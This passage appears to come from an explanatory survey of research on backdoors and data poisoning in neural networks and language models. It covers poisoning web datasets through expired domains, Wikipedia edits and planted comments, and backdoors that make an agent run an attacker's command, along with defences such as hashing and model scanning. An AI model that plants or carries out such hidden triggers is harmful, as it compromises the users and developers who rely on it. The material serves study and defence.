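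Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, go further for a restricted class of deep networks. With suitable settings, even unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored weights from honest ones. Their proof has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
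- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor's owner can add a secret vector to any input and leave the output almost unchanged, so the network gives nearly the same output for two very different pictures. This could help someone get a recognition system to accept a false match, but it does not let them choose any label. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the key to the Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues gives its owner no real advantage, since someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are at least as strong.

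A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. The noise added in randomized smoothing can mask a trigger if the customer knows the trigger's maximum size, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger. A trainer could also prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also specify the whole procedure in advance, which is difficult for someone who hired the trainer for its expertise.

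## Poisoning the training data of language models

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker usually has to train the network or supply some of its pictures. An outsider can also poison a language model by publishing text on the public web, where developers collect training data. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of this text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using smaller sets of examples that developers choose more carefully. Researchers have found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining. Planting harmful behaviour that survives post-training has so far required much more poisoned data.

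### How an outsider's text gets in

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten large collections of web pictures with captions or names. The makers of these collections usually publish only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one can change the pictures that later users download while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each collection. They bought several domains for each collection, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

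Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be more than enough for an attack to succeed. Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time.

An attacker could also poison Wikipedia, which most language models learn from, by editing a page shortly before it is copied into a snapshot of the encyclopedia. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on the snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when a page was copied. Pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time the edit. Carlini and colleagues compared the timing of past snapshots with how long editors took to undo changes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no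 edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied three probabilities:

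- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments were still there after a program had extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that developers use to remove poor or non-English text.

The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments, to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set. Planted advertisements failed completely because their text does not appear in the extracted page. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, so they may have overestimated how many sites would accept them. They also tested only one set of filters.

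### A percentage or a number of documents?

Early experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect after post-training. These attacks aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, reveal the private text in a prompt, or favour certain products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not last. The gibberish attack persisted even with 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

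If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which gives 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, with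 three training runs for each number. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

They measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

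The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. For the largest model, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

of the training data. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, it is 0.0035%. The share differs by a factor of about 22, but the backdoor worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

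This result differs less from earlier work than the gap between 0.1% and 0.00016% suggests. The lowest rate Zhang and colleagues tested was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, which is 1 million tokens, or about 600 documents of the same length. Their gibberish attack had already worked with a similar amount of poison. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not tell whether the number of documents or the percentage mattered.

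Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on smaller datasets. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In another test, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted the success rate with

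0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so it should not be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

### What survives further training

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, useful to an attacker mostly for disrupting a service. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents, and they did not post-train their 72 models.

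They did test the persistence of a related backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. They then imitated safety training with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples were unusually well suited to removing the backdoor because they taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to rely on general training.

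Later training on clean examples also removed most of a planted opinion. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, chose the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean instruction-following examples, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest models kept more of the bias.

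### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: worked examples, comparisons of better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring.

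They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant ran the command when the trigger appeared. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, as in indirect prompt injection. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a victim's computer without the attacker doing anything.

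The table shows results for declarations after all post-training. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size (weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries per prompt greatly raises the measured success rate. If each try had an independent 8% chance of success, 93% of prompts would count as successes. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

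Demonstrations did far worse, succeeding on 3.2% of prompts with the file-path trigger and none with the rare string in the largest model. This may be because post-training replaces one style of conversation with another but does not correct a false fact. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

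This experiment is stronger evidence of danger than the gibberish result, because the behaviour is harmful and survived a full course of post-training. But it took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 (0.0005% of the data) with the rare-string trigger, the success rate in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in the runs they compared. The lower-dose results are noisy, with only one run at each dose, and 20 times as much poison gave a success rate of only 0.8%. A few hundred documents may therefore be too few for this kind of attack, though the researchers did not try smaller amounts with the more effective file-path trigger.

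The effect of model size is also unsettled. The agent backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the preference for a company faded more in larger models after post-training. Hu and colleagues expect the leading commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but the commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments.

### Small fine-tuning datasets

Companies often fine-tune language models on datasets from public repositories, and an attacker can poison this training with very few examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples trained models to mention a particular year, animal, place or name when writing poems, stories or other creative texts, without any trigger. In a test on poems, they tried 16 versions of the attack on 12 open models. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average,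 and for 11 of the models, the most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time. Larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable. Scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point, so those tests would not expose the attack. The same method could insert a product or a political slogan, which could do more harm than an unwanted place name in a poem.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

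*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up traits from another model's unrelated output when both start from the same weights. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts.

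The effect also appeared when no model had written the poison. The table gives the share of trigger-containing test inputs that produced the planted behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Poison without the added clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
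| Labelling a digit "7", in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The digit result concerns digit classes that the attacker had not poisoned. The trigger nearly always worked on classes that had carried it in training, with or without the extra data.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can link the German habit to the task and largely ignore the name. Clean lists contain the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

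L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 similar clean lists raises it to 76%.

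The effect disappeared when the poisoned examples had no trigger, and it was weaker or absent when the clean data came from a different kind of task. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues tested only the digit classifier and two small fine-tuned language models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. It already matters for checking data, however, because a company could train a model on a supplier's dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing that dataset with its own data.

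### Securing the data

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the makers of a dataset publish the hash of every picture, users can discard pictures that have changed since. After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, six of the datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download program. Three large datasets published later did not include hashes.

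Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Owners had probably resized or re-saved most of the other online pictures. A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, so it does not protect against text that was poisoned from the start.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or delay the release of each snapshot so that trusted editors could undo vandalism first. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

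Provenance records, which show where text came from, could help defend against planted comments. Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, separating visitors' comments from the rest of a page and giving less weight to sites that accept anonymous posts. Existing filters removed most of the pages with planted comments, but they removed a similar share of pages with genuine ones, so they were filtering by page quality rather than detecting poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The declarations used against agents would also be hard to filter because they read like normal documentation.

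### Scanning finished models

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text freely, because it may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and checks whether they change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

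The method is less promising when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the free-generation step on a model with a backdoor for obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Tests often use about as many poisoned models as clean ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one with ten of each for every architecture. Poisoned models are presumably much rarer in actual use. If 1 model in 1,000 were poisoned, a scanner with a false alarm rate of 1% would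 flag about ten clean models for every poisoned one.

Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) could distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, the features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off would not reliably disable the backdoor. Removing one known trigger phrase may not be enough either, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off planted behaviour.

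Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, restricting what the agent can reach and asking a person to approve risky commands. These precautions do not depend on finding the trigger and also limit the damage from prompt injection.

### Attempts on the open web

In these studies, researchers planted the backdoors in models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Real attackers have poisoned systems that learn directly from users, such as Tay and Gmail's spam filter, but evidence of attacks on web-scale training sets is much harder to find.

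Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoning in two of the image datasets by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different images. In the smaller dataset, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although millions of domains had at least one altered image. Their search ended in 2022 and covered only expired domains, so it could not have detected poisoned comments or Wikipedia edits.
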